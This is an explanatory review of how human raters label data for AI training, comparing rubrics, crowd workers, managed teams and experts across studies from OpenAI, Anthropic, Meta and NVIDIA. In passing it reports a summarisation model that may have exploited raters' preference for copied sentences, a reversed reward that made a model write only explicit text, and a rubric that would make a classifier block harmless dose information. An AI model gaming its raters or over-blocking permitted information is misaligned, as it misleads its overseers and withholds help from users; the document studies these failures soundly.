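Researchers can isolate the effect of a rubric by using random groups or by giving the same people two versions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) clarified one of their rubrics and relabelled the same texts, and agreement among the three of them rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64.

*RubricBench* (2026) comes closer to testing accuracy. Two experienced raters chose the better of two chatbot answers for 100 tasks, using rubrics written by people and rubrics written by Google's Gemini model. They picked the benchmark's preferred answer 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% with Gemini's; guessing would give 50%. The benchmark supplied both the human rubrics and the preferred answers, which probably favours the human rubrics. Even so, the drop is large given that the same two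 people used both sets of rubrics.

A change of instructions also helped a group of well-paid experts. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) hired raters through Surge AI to judge models' answers to questions about images. In pilots, some raters flagged points that the image couldn't settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers therefore told raters to concentrate on major errors, and to count major omissions as well, since a caption such as "this is a photo of a person" is accurate but inadequate. They also explained what counted as a major error in reading the image, reasoning and knowledge.

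After these changes, the share of answers on which all three raters agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%, equivalent to a rise in pairwise agreement from 74% to 83%. What the researchers call "non-disagreement" about which answer was better also rose, from 63% to 75%. These figures compare pilots with the final instructions, so differences in items or raters may explain part of the improvement.

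Some of the gain probably came from giving raters less to disagree about. That makes sense if small flaws don't matter to the user, but a rubric for medication answers would have to class one wrong unit as a major error. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), removing the option of partial credit also raised agreement between people and model judges, by about 20 percentage points. But two options leave less room for disagreement than three, so agreement can rise even if the judgements are no better.

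Practice seems to improve labels less than a clearer rubric does. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had the same people identify techniques of social influence before and after a long labelling project. They became faster, but their agreement (alpha) rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, which wasn't statistically significant. Alpha rose slightly among experts, from 0.383 to 0.405, and stayed at about 0.29 among non-experts.

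Discussion may help more. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), graduate students marked where to divide citizens' contributions to a public consultation. A third of the way through, they met to discuss items on which their labels differed widely. The average disagreement score then fell from 0.10 to 0.08. The researchers credit the meeting, but the study had no comparison group that continued without one.

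### Can a crowd be trained?

Researchers had trained crowd workers successfully well before language models became popular. In *Controlled Crowdsourcing for High-Quality QA-SRL Annotation*, Roit, Klein and colleagues (2019) asked Mechanical Turk workers to break sentences into questions and answers about who did what to whom. An earlier project had used untrained workers and missed many of the answers.

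Roit and colleagues ran an open trial round and invited workers who had done reasonably well to read a short rubric. They then completed two practice rounds of 15 verbs and received an email listing their errors and omissions after each. Training took about two hours of each worker's time and half an hour of a trainer's. The researchers kept 11 of the 30 people who took part. In the main work, two of these workers labelled each verb independently and a third merged their answers.

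Three of the researchers compiled a reference set of correct answers without knowing which project each answer came from. The new labels included 95.5% of that set, compared with 70.5% for the earlier project. Precision, the share of given answers that were correct, was about the same, at 88.0% for the new labels and 86.4% for the earlier ones. The cost per verb rose from about 51 to 54 cents.

Training doesn't explain all of the improvement, though. In the earlier project, one worker found the answers and others only checked them. If one untrained worker finds 70.5% of the answers, two who miss things independently would together find 91% (1 − 0.295²). Real workers tend to overlook the same difficult cases, so the true figure would be lower, but adding a second worker could still explain much of the improvement. Selection also contributed, since nearly two-thirds of the trainees didn't make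 the final group. Other researchers later reused the method for *QA-Align* (2021) and reported matching quality.

*What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in which Mechanical Turk workers wrote multiple-choice questions about short passages. This is a different job from rating, but the trial tested several ways of managing a crowd. A baseline group only wrote questions, and a second group also explained each one. The other two groups took a tutorial with quizzes, followed by three rounds of writing, feedback and selection. Experts graded the work in one of these groups. In the other, promoted crowd workers took over most of the grading after the first round. Only 20% of those who completed the tutorial reached the final round.

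The researchers wanted questions that were clear to people but hard for models, so they took the questions on which all human answerers agreed. They then measured how far the accuracy of two models, RoBERTa and UnifiedQA, fell below human accuracy.

| Protocol | Gap to RoBERTa (points) | Gap to UnifiedQA (points) | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.0 | 2.9 | $1.75 |
| Written explanations | 5.5 | 2.9 | $2.00 |
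| Mostly crowd feedback | 9.7 | 1.4 | $5.00 |
| Expert feedback | 13.9 | 6.7 | $3.76 |

Expert feedback and selection roughly doubled the gap for both models. Asking for explanations helped little, partly because about half of a sample of them were duplicates or near-duplicates. The weakness of crowd feedback matters most for rating, because graders in both trained groups applied the same written rubric. Agreement (alpha) was 0.65 among the experts but only 0.33 among the crowd workers, who had passed the tutorial and ranked in the top fifth for their own writing, so being good at the task evidently didn't make them consistent judges of other people's work.

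Crowd workers can also learn from tests. *Re-TACRED* (2021) relabelled the whole of TACRED, the dataset with the disputed error rate, and gave workers a separate test for each of eight groups of sentences. Each test taught workers the distinctions in its group, and they needed a perfect score to continue. Some passed and then clicked at random to save time. Hidden control items exposed this, and about 10% of workers lost access.

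Crowd workers can be trained too, but Roit and colleagues built something close to a managed team on a crowd platform when they chose 11 people, taught them and began to audit their work. With a permanent team, the buyer doesn't have to repeat this work for each project. Training in Nangia's expert group took six to seven hours and cost about $120 for each worker who qualified. This helped add roughly $2 to the price of each of about 1,600 questions. If the same people had stayed to write ten times as many, the extra cost would have fallen to about 20 cents per question.

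A stable team can also keep bad habits. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three raters judged the sentiment of tweets over many batches. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine by the sixth batch, and disagreements between "negative" and "neutral" became more common in the late batches. The raters' speed on individual tweets wasn't related to whether they agreed, so haste isn't an obvious explanation. A manager would need to repeat calibration sessions during a project to catch such drift.

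### Agreement on a wrong rule

The most serious objection to rubric training is that it can make raters consistently wrong. If the rubric said that every specific dose is unsafe, a well-trained team would agree almost perfectly that the paracetamol answer is unsafe. A classifier trained on the team's labels would then block information that is on the packet.

*RubricBench* reports a case in which a model-written rubric reversed a safety verdict. A user had asked for explicit, fetishistic content about a celebrity. The human rubric required a refusal, but the model-written one listed details from the request that the answer should include, so the answer that broke the policy passed and the refusal failed.

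Clarifying a rubric won't necessarily expose this sort of mistake. *Agreement Without Alignment* tested a procedure for clarifying rubrics without human labels, and found that model judges agreed more with one another afterwards but no more with people. Trained human raters could also come to agree more without labelling more accurately. Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing every unclear text into one category may raise agreement while making the labels less valid. A good revision also needn't raise agreement. In *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), a dataset of results from clinical trials, average kappa was 0.748 under the first rubric and 0.738 under the second, measured on different abstracts, but the researchers considered the changes crucial.

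One reply, from Röttger and colleagues, is that people can read, challenge and correct a written rule. The published instructions for *Multimodal RewardBench* are an example. They list "reasoning error" among the major errors but describe it as "fully addressing the question with accurate reasoning and a consistent final answer", which is the opposite of an error. The experts probably understood what the researchers meant, but any reader can find and fix the mistake, which wouldn't be possible if a supervisor had passed it on in conversation.

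Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025) argue in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* that a rubric is incomplete if people need training to apply it, and that what they learn in training should be added to it. They tested this with GPT-4o, which had to find and classify disease names in medical abstracts. Its score against expert labels, where 1 is perfect, was 0.46 with the original rubric, 0.50 after a model revised the rubric based on earlier errors, and 0.58 when a human expert made the revisions. The rater was a model and the scores were still modest, but a new rater or a crowd worker could use the same improved rubric.

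Outsiders can't correct an unpublished rubric, but the developer can at least test a rule by comparing the trained raters' labels with the judgments of people who haven't learned it. For the paracetamol question, it could ask several pharmacists to judge a sample of answers without the rubric. If they regularly approve answers that the trained team marks unsafe, the developer should reconsider the rule before training more raters to apply it.

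## What have AI developers found with their own raters?

OpenAI's raters agreed with its researchers much more often after the company began training them and answering their questions, but the task and the models changed at the same time. Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA have also described large projects with their own raters. None of these projects was designed to compare a crowd with a managed team on the same answers, so they are only indirect evidence of which is better.

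### OpenAI buys labels through an interface

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 model to continue stories in a happy or vivid style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. They bought the labels from Scale AI, whose raters were freelancers that OpenAI didn't manage. OpenAI explained each task to Scale AI with short instructions and up to about 100 worked examples. Its software then sent Scale AI a text with four candidate continuations or summaries, and Scale AI sent back the number of the one a rater thought best.

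Scale AI tested the freelancers with gold questions. To create them, a few trusted raters labelled a large set of items, and Scale AI kept those on which several of them agreed. The original model had written all the answers in these items, so the gold questions began to look different from the ordinary work as training changed the model's style. OpenAI also wanted labels almost immediately so that raters were always judging the latest version of the model. By the time Scale AI identified a poor rater, some of that person's labels might already have gone into the reward model.

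Two researchers later labelled a sample of the same items. They agreed with each other about 62% of the time on happy continuations and 61% on Reddit summaries, where guessing would give 25%. A researcher and a rater agreed 44% of the time on continuations and 38% on summaries, and two raters agreed 38% and 46% of the time. These figures come from the appendix. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and raters, so either the appendix or the main text must be wrong. In both versions, researchers agreed with raters much less often than with each other.

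After training on 60,000 labels, the summarization model copied whole sentences from the original text 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but they liked the first three sentences of the original text even better than the model's summaries.

The raters may simply have been following their instructions, which told them to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. Copied sentences are usually true, and when the researchers checked 30 of the model's summaries of each kind, 26 and 29 were accurate. But checking for copied sentences is also quick, so raters in a hurry may have used it as a shortcut. Ziegler and colleagues thought the model might be exploiting this habit, but didn't establish that it was. They acknowledged that the raters had judged something different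 from the quality the researchers wanted, and that the researchers had failed to notice in time. They also warned against relying on Scale AI's raters to evaluate a model that had learned to produce what those raters preferred.

In one project, a coding error reversed the reward. The instructions told raters to score sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else. The raters had no quick way to report the problem, and the researchers, who were asleep, found out only when training had finished. The researchers suggested that any rater should be able to stop the training.

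### OpenAI trains its raters

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to Reddit summaries with a much closer relationship to the raters. OpenAI recruited them through the freelancing site Upwork and two vendors, Scale AI and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour. It managed the work as follows:

1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few raters, and then wrote the instructions.
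2. New raters completed paid training. For some items they saw at once which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who reached a minimum speed and level of agreement continued.
3. In the main work, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post, then compared two summaries on a nine-point scale.
4. About 10–20% of each rater's items came from a shared pool, which let the researchers compare raters and show them where they disagreed.
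5. Raters could ask questions in a chat room, at office hours and sometimes on video calls. OpenAI kept good raters for the whole project and dismissed the weakest.

On one subset of the comparisons, which contained only summaries from one model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The standard errors are two and four percentage points, respectively, so this doesn't show that raters were better than researchers at predicting a researcher's choice. Across the whole training set, the estimated agreement between raters and researchers was 73%, ranging from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest.

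The 2019 and 2020 figures are easier to compare after a rough correction for guessing, which puts them on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. For Reddit summaries in 2019, the researchers' agreement with one another was 0.48, and their agreement with raters was 0.17, or 0.28 if the main text is right. In 2020, the figures were 0.46 and 0.54. The researchers found the task about as hard as before, but the raters now agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with one another. This is probably the best evidence in OpenAI's work that training and regular contact help, though it compares loosely managed freelancers with closely managed ones, not an open crowd with a team.

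It is still weak evidence, because choosing the best of four summaries is a different task from choosing between two, and the summaries came from different models. OpenAI had also switched from live labelling to large batches, which gave it time to check the work. The better summaries in 2020 are even harder to attribute to the raters, because the new models were much larger and the training method had changed.

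Stiennon and colleagues also found that taking the majority label from three raters increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If raters had made independent errors and the researchers had always been right, agreement would have reached 81%. The smaller gain could mean that raters shared some errors, or that the researchers were sometimes wrong. OpenAI still usually collected one label per comparison, to cover more comparisons.

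Removing raters with poor agreement did not improve the reward model. Labels given with little confidence were less useful than confident ones, but leaving them out made the reward model worse. These raters had already passed a test, and OpenAI had dismissed the weakest, so even the poorer labels probably contained some information. A buyer with many raters who click at random might well get a different result.

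### OpenAI screens contractors for InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same approach to almost anything a customer might ask, producing InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and selected them on four criteria: how well they agreed with researchers about which text was sensitive, how well their rankings of answers matched the researchers' rankings, how well they wrote replies to delicate requests, and which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI set soft cut-offs of 75% agreement for the first two but made the final choice subjectively.

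For each prompt, a rater ranked between four and nine answers, which produced between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. These comparisons aren't independent, because a rater who misunderstands the prompt may get most of them wrong. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together as separate labels, the reward model overfitted, learning details of the training data that didn't carry over to new prompts. They therefore kept all the comparisons from one ranking together in training.

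OpenAI's selected raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired from the same sources without a screening test, labelled none of the training data and agreed 77.3% of the time. The margins of error are about 1.5 points or less, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Screening evidently isn't necessary for high agreement, but it may still have been useful. OpenAI had chosen the first group for their judgement of sensitive material and their agreement with researchers, which wouldn't necessarily make them agree with one another.

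A more useful test split the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the remaining group. Most of what the models learned therefore applied across the team rather than only to individual raters. But all five groups had been selected and instructed in the same way, so the test can't reveal a bias that the whole team shared.

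OpenAI asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers really cared about. The researchers also stopped asking whether an answer was "potentially harmful", since raters had to speculate about how someone might use it. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the answer contained violent content or gave harmful advice.

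### Anthropic relies on a lightly checked crowd

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in the same year. Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk who held the platform's "master" qualification, and others on Upwork. Workers chatted with a model and chose the better of two replies at each turn. They mostly decided for themselves what was helpful or harmful, because the researchers hoped that a large, varied data set would be as useful as a smaller one with more checks.

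The researchers selected workers by reading samples of their side of the conversations, without checking their labels. They assumed that people who wrote well would also judge well, which was convenient but doubtful. In Nangia's 2021 trial with question writers, crowd workers who ranked in the top fifth for their own writing were inconsistent judges of other people's writing.

When Bai and colleagues later compared labels on about 320 items, workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. The researchers considered this poor compared with OpenAI's results. But they suspected that the sample was unusually hard, because their reward model also scored several points lower on it than on the full test set. Workers often preferred replies with broken web links, which they could have discovered by clicking them. The researchers had told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but hadn't expected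 them to check many facts.

Yet the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, even though it was trained on the workers' labels. Training presumably averaged out some of the workers' random errors.

One of the project's main problems came from the question workers were asked. In conversations meant to provoke the model, they had to choose the *more* harmful reply, so the data showed what to avoid but little about how to handle a difficult request well. Early models learned to recommend therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. A managed team asked the same question would have produced data with the same gap.

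Although Anthropic used Mechanical Turk, roughly 20 prolific workers supplied about 80% of the data early on. Anthropic kept in touch with its preferred workers by email and in a Slack channel, and they formed a fairly stable group. It gave them little training and did almost no auditing of their labels.

### Meta tests a vendor's raters

Meta asked much more of candidates before they started. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on its open chat model, describes four tests:

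- A 50-minute test covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing. Candidates needed 90% on the first part to continue.
- A test of 42 questions covered sensitive topics and the ranking of answers, with two writing exercises. Candidates had to match Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers.
- A test of 31 questions asked candidates to grade and rank answers, and they had to agree with Meta's team on more than 26.
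- Candidates then wrote answers to at least six prompts, which Meta's staff graded.

Content managers also reviewed the work. They corrected small mistakes and rejected anything that needed major changes, explaining why. Their criteria included spelling and consistency with the conversation, so they seem to have been checking answers that raters wrote as examples for the model. It is unclear from the description whether anyone reviewed the more than 1.4 million preference labels that Meta collected.

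Meta's raters labelled helpfulness and safety separately, with different guidelines. For safety, they also recorded which answers were safe. Both answers were safe in 47% of the safety comparisons and both were unsafe in 35%. In the remaining 18%, only one answer was safe, and the rater preferred it. Meta excluded cases where the rater preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it assumed the safer answer was better. The published percentages therefore can't show how often raters made that choice.

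*Llama 2* also reports that labels from different platforms and vendors led to "markedly different" model performance, but it gives no figures for the difference and doesn't name the suppliers. Meta got better results when it replaced millions of outside examples with fewer, cleaner ones from its own vendor projects, and it eventually collected 27,540 of these. They were written answers, so the finding may not apply to preference labels.

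### NVIDIA adds raters and discards labels

NVIDIA's vendor-run rating project changed over several years, as its series of public data sets shows. For *HelpSteer* (2023), Scale AI supplied about 200 American raters, and at least two people reviewed each rating before NVIDIA did its own checks. But only one rater scored each answer, so NVIDIA couldn't measure inter-rater agreement.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) increased the number of raters to about 1,000. Three people scored each answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores were more than two points apart. Agreement on helpfulness was 0.465 (weighted kappa) in the first labels. NVIDIA and Scale AI then clarified the rubric, for example by explaining how to judge helpfulness when the prompt was unclear. They also removed raters who often disagreed with others and kept only the three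 closest scores for each answer. Kappa rose to 0.706, and then to 0.791 after NVIDIA dropped items whose remaining scores were still far apart.

Some of the improvement may come from the clearer rubric, but much of it follows automatically from removing disagreement. NVIDIA and its vendor discarded about half of the ratings. The initial figure of 0.465 better reflects how consistently a large vendor workforce applied the original rubric.

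Wang and colleagues also tested the data in a way that didn't depend on agreement. They trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on each of four public data sets and measured how often the resulting reward models gave the right answer the higher score on a benchmark called RewardBench. The model trained on *HelpSteer2* reached 88.8%, compared with 79.1% for Open Assistant, 73.9% for Anthropic's crowd labels, and 66.1% for the first *HelpSteer*.

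The gap between *HelpSteer2* and Anthropic's crowd-labelled data is better evidence about the data sets as a whole than about rater management. *HelpSteer2* did better with only about 10,000 pairs of answers, but the first *HelpSteer*, which also came from a managed vendor workforce with repeated human review, did worse than Anthropic's data. The data sets differ in their prompts, in the models that wrote the answers, and in what raters had to do. Anthropic's included many harmful requests, for instance, while the first *HelpSteer* concentrated on business tasks.

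In a follow-up, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), NVIDIA used a language model to classify the reasons raters gave for their choices. About 90% mentioned qualities close to those in the rubric, while 6% mentioned style and 1% flattery or similar factors. NVIDIA took this as a sign that its guidance had worked. The result suggests that raters knew the rubric, but people may be swayed by style and still write about correctness, especially when they know the buyer wants them to.

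### Why these agreement figures don't form a ranking

The published figures cover different tasks and use different measures:

| Source | Task | Options | Whose labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 4 | Rater and researcher | 38% (46% in the main text) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit summaries, one subset | 2 | Rater and researcher | 77% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to varied requests | 4–9, ranked | Two raters | 72.6% screened, 77.3% unscreened |
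| Bai and colleagues | Replies in conversation | 2 | Worker and researcher | About 63% |
| *Llama 2* | Helpfulness of finished models | 7-point scale | Three raters | Gwet's AC2 of 0.37–0.55 |
| *HelpSteer2* | Helpfulness of one answer | 5-point scale | Pairs of raters | Weighted kappa of 0.465 at first, 0.791 after filtering |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Strength of preference between answers | 6 | Pairs of raters | Weighted kappa of 0.86–0.90 after filtering |

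Gwet's AC2, another statistic that corrects for chance agreement, can't be converted into a weighted kappa or a percentage without the individual labels. Agreement with a researcher also measures something different from agreement between raters.

The difficulty of a comparison can affect agreement as much as the choice of raters. In Meta's evaluation, agreement between raters, measured by AC2, was near the bottom of its range when two models were about equally good and near the top when one was clearly better. Similarly, Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the rater's choice 80.7% of the time when the rater had called an answer "significantly better", but only 54.7% when the difference was negligible or the rater was unsure. A developer could report higher agreement just by choosing answers that differ more in quality. Agreement may also fall as models improve and their answers become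 harder to separate.

The wording of the question changes the result too. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), a study of training with separate safety labels, crowd workers agreed 69.0% of the time about which answer was more helpful and 66.5% about which was safer, but only 61.7% when asked for one overall preference. Workers who agree about helpfulness and safety separately can still disagree about how to weigh one against the other. The difference of about seven points between the helpfulness and overall questions is larger than the gap between OpenAI's screened and unscreened raters.

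To isolate the effect of management, a developer would have to assign the same pairs of answers at random to a crowd and a managed team, with the same form and rubric. It would then have to compare both sets of labels with independent judgements before discarding any.

### What developers disclose

In 2024, Wang and colleagues complained that most leading models came with little information about their preference data. They wrote that Meta had disclosed only the number of comparisons for Llama 2. That was too harsh, since Meta's report also described the four tests and the review process, but outsiders can't inspect the labels from a description. OpenAI's summary comparisons from 2020 and Anthropic's conversations are public, so researchers can check them for errors that the developers missed.

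Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of labelling. Raters chose the better of two answers, marked how strongly they preferred it on a four-level scale, and could then edit it to improve it. Meta also checked the data and gave raters feedback. This explains the procedure, but a reader would need the error rates before and after feedback to judge whether it worked.

Two papers from 2025 include more of the material that raters used. NVIDIA published the labels and instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, and Wang and colleagues explain that some pairs have an overall preference of zero because raters leaned slightly in opposite directions. Readers could not see this disagreement if NVIDIA had released only a winner for each pair. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a project in which language models labelled preferences alongside people. The developers gave the models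 almost the same guideline as the human raters, along with up to eight labelled examples, and published the full prompts.

Both projects produced data for reward models, so they don't show how OpenAI or Anthropic now selects and checks raters for its main chatbots. The companies' detailed accounts from 2022 describe much weaker models, whose mistakes were often easier to spot.

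## How closely do crowd labels match expert labels?

AI developers have mostly compared their raters with their own researchers. Academic studies have given the same items to crowd workers and to people with relevant expertise. In these studies, the majority label from screened crowd workers sometimes comes close to an expert's. Individual workers are less reliable, and crowds do worst when experts apply a professional standard that the workers have never learned.

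### Expertise, training and supervision

Experts and crowd workers can differ in subject expertise, task training and supervision, and studies tend not to separate these differences. Subject expertise is what a rater knows about the field before seeing the task, such as a pharmacist's knowledge of safe doses. Task training covers the particular rubric, and supervision continues after work begins.

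A pharmacist working alone with an unfamiliar rubric has expertise but no training or supervision, while a managed team of generalists may have plenty of both but little expertise. So if a study finds that professors label better than anonymous workers, a developer still can't tell whether to hire professors, train the workers or pay someone to check the workers' labels. The professors may also have designed the study, which would give them a stronger reason to concentrate.

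### MultiPref and the meaning of "expert"

MultiPref, a public data set of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers, could separate the effect of expertise from other differences between raters better than most data sets. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports that four people with different levels of expertise judged each pair. All of them came from the same vetted panel, Prolific. The project defined expertise by education, such as whether a rater had a bachelor's or graduate degree. That is a loose definition, since a degree in biology doesn't help much with judging a poem.

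A useful analysis would calculate agreement among experts, among ordinary workers, and between the two groups. If only the experts agree with one another, the workers are probably careless or confused. If each group agrees internally but not with the other, the groups are applying different standards, and collecting more votes from the same crowd won't help. If agreement is equally low everywhere, the answers are probably hard to tell apart.

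Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, report one weighted kappa of 0.268 for all MultiPref raters, so readers can't use it to distinguish between these explanations. But they released the individual labels, and the data set records raters' expertise, so other researchers can calculate kappa separately by expertise.

Their analysis of why raters disagreed suggests that expertise could settle only a small share of disagreements, because experts can judge whether an answer is correct but have no special authority on how long it should be. Raters disagreed on about 39% of pairs, not counting cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. The researchers examined a small sample of these disagreements and often found more than one cause. Length played a part in 38%, and formatting and unclear requests in 20% each. Factual mistakes and other errors played a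 part in only 14%.

This probably understates the value of experts, because the researchers looked only at pairs on which raters disagreed and so may have left out false claims that all four raters missed. Hosking and colleagues reported in 2023 that crowd workers overlooked factual errors in model outputs, and Nakamura and colleagues cite this work among the reasons not to treat human labels as an error-free standard. Models have changed a great deal since then, so workers may now miss errors at a different rate. More recent comparisons of crowds and experts have mostly concerned tone, topic or hostility, which raters can judge from the text alone, so they provide little evidence about whether crowds now check facts.

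### Judging empathy

Crowd workers fell well short of experts at judging how well people comforted one another. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) used 200 text conversations, 50 from each of four data sets. In each conversation, one person described a problem and another offered support. The data sets had 21 rating questions between them. Some were about behaviour, such as whether the supporter gave unsolicited advice, and others were about how the reply would make someone feel.

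The experts were three of the study's authors: two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. They used the same questions and scales as the crowd and received only a brief overview of each data set, so the study mainly tests subject expertise.

The median weighted kappa across questions was 0.33 between the crowd's score and the middle of the three experts' scores. The median between pairs of experts was 0.58. The crowd's kappas range from 0.12 to 0.70 in the results table. The paper's text gives a range of 0.10 to 0.63 and, in one passage, a median of 0.20, but neither matches the table.

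The crowd also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated a personal trouble as something that happens to everyone. One crowd worker agreed, but others thought the reply validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more, or showed understanding.

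If workers score more generously than experts, weighted kappa falls even when both put the replies in the same order. Suppose an expert gives four replies scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a worker gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Weighted kappa is then 0.71, although the two raters rank the replies identically. A developer could correct a constant shift like this by subtracting a point, but that wouldn't correct the scores of workers who mistake a dismissive reply for a kind one.

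The crowd's agreement with the experts varied with the type of question. In the data set with the most questions, agreement was 0.33 or 0.34 on emotional support, practical advice and the effort put into the reply, but only 0.14 to 0.20 on whether the reply would make someone feel understood, accepted or cared for. In another data set, it was 0.43 on whether the supporter encouraged the person to say more, but 0.12 on whether the supporter dismissed the person's emotions. Workers evidently found it easier to recognise a question or a piece of advice than to judge its effect.

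Even so, the crowd didn't always match experts well on visible features. Pairs of experts agreed at 0.69 to 0.81 on practical advice, about twice the crowd's figure. Across all 21 questions, experts' agreement with one another correlated at only 0.17 with the crowd's agreement with experts. So a developer can't assume that a crowd will match experts on a question just because experts agree with one another.

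### A group with an hour's training

One of the four data sets, EPITOME, came from raters with some training and supervision. Its creators hired eight people through Upwork, trained them for up to an hour with feedback on 100 labels, and spot-checked their work. Kumar and colleagues conclude that training didn't close the gap. They cite the question of whether the supporter explored the person's feelings, on which the trained raters agreed with the experts at 0.51 and pairs of experts agreed at 0.74 to 0.84.

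Their table is more favourable to training if the other questions count too. The comparison needs an adjustment, however, because the middle of three experts' scores contains less random error than a single expert's score and is therefore easier to match. If the experts share a standard and make independent errors, and if kappa behaves like a correlation, a fourth expert of the same quality should agree with the middle score at about:

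expected agreement = r × √(3 / (1 + 2r))

Here *r* is the average agreement between two experts. For EPITOME, *r* is 0.55, so a fourth expert should reach about 0.66. The table below applies this calculation to the average kappas in each data set.

| Data set | Preparation of the crowd | Crowd labels per conversation | Crowd with experts | Two experts | Fourth expert (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
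| Empathetic Dialogues | None reported | 2 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| EPITOME | Up to an hour's training, feedback and spot checks | 1 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Perceived Empathy | None reported | 2–4 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Lend an Ear | Examples for each question | 2–11 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

EPITOME's trained raters came closest to the experts, even though EPITOME had only one label per conversation and the other data sets averaged several. This suggests that a modest amount of training and checking helps, but the evidence is weak because the data sets contain different conversations and ask different questions, and EPITOME's raters used a simpler three-point scale instead of one with five or seven points. They also had both training and spot checks, so we can't tell from this comparison which was useful.

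### Classifying political texts

Nakamura and colleagues tested a more general kind of expertise. The three researchers, all doctoral students trained in political science, took one concept from each of 14 published studies, such as negative campaigning or moral rhetoric, and labelled 100 texts per study for whether the concept was present. They also recruited 165 Americans through CloudResearch Connect, another online panel, and randomly assigned each person 20 texts from one study, with the same codebook (rubric). Thirteen language models had also labelled the texts, and the 20 chosen from each study were the ten on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least.

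The students' agreement with one another varied widely. Their alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning and slightly below zero, no better than chance, for emotive rhetoric. Alpha averaged 0.61 in the seven studies where the students were more consistent and 0.28 in the other seven. In both groups of studies, crowd workers agreed with the students less than the students agreed with one another.

Some of the crowd's disagreement came from texts that the students also found difficult. Two randomly chosen crowd labels for the same text were about 10 percentage points more likely to differ if the students had disagreed about that text than if they had been unanimous. Replacing the crowd with students would therefore have reduced the disagreement without removing it.

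Neither group had a trainer or supervisor, and the students avoided discussing difficult cases. This comparison therefore has fewer confounding factors than most, but the students had advantages besides their education. They had prepared the codebooks themselves, with help from a language model, and the results were for their own paper. The crowd workers were seeing the codebook for the first time and had little reason to reread it.

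Specialist knowledge may have mattered less than these advantages. For two of the studies, on climate security and fiscal policy, the researchers also obtained labels from scholars who knew the subject well. They compared the students' labels with these and with the original labels from three studies, and found no systematic sign that the students disagreed with other qualified people more than with each other. Specialists labelled only some of the texts, so the researchers could have missed a small difference.

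Revising the codebook more than doubled the students' alpha on one task. The new version added clearer definitions, explicit rules about what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. Some crowd workers received it, but the paper's main results don't show whether it helped them. Two of the smaller language models performed worse with the more detailed rules. Hurried workers might also struggle with a longer document, so a developer should test a revised rubric on the people who will use it.

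### Hostile comments on TikTok

The strongest evidence in favour of a crowd comes from a study of German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) asked raters whether each comment was hostile to immigrants. The hard part was separating hostility towards people from criticism of immigration policy.

In an early pilot with a single question, agreement was very low, with a Fleiss' kappa (another measure corrected for chance) of 0.175. The researchers then had raters decide first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. With this two-step form, six raters reached an alpha of 0.49 on 200 comments. They agreed more about a comment's subject than about whether it was negative.

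An expert who hadn't seen the crowd's labels answered the same two questions for 120 comments. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, a kappa of 0.73. Where the crowd had been unanimous, agreement was 96.3%, so at least ten of the 14 disagreements were on comments that had split the crowd. A developer could send the comments that split the crowd to an expert, although that adds to the cost.

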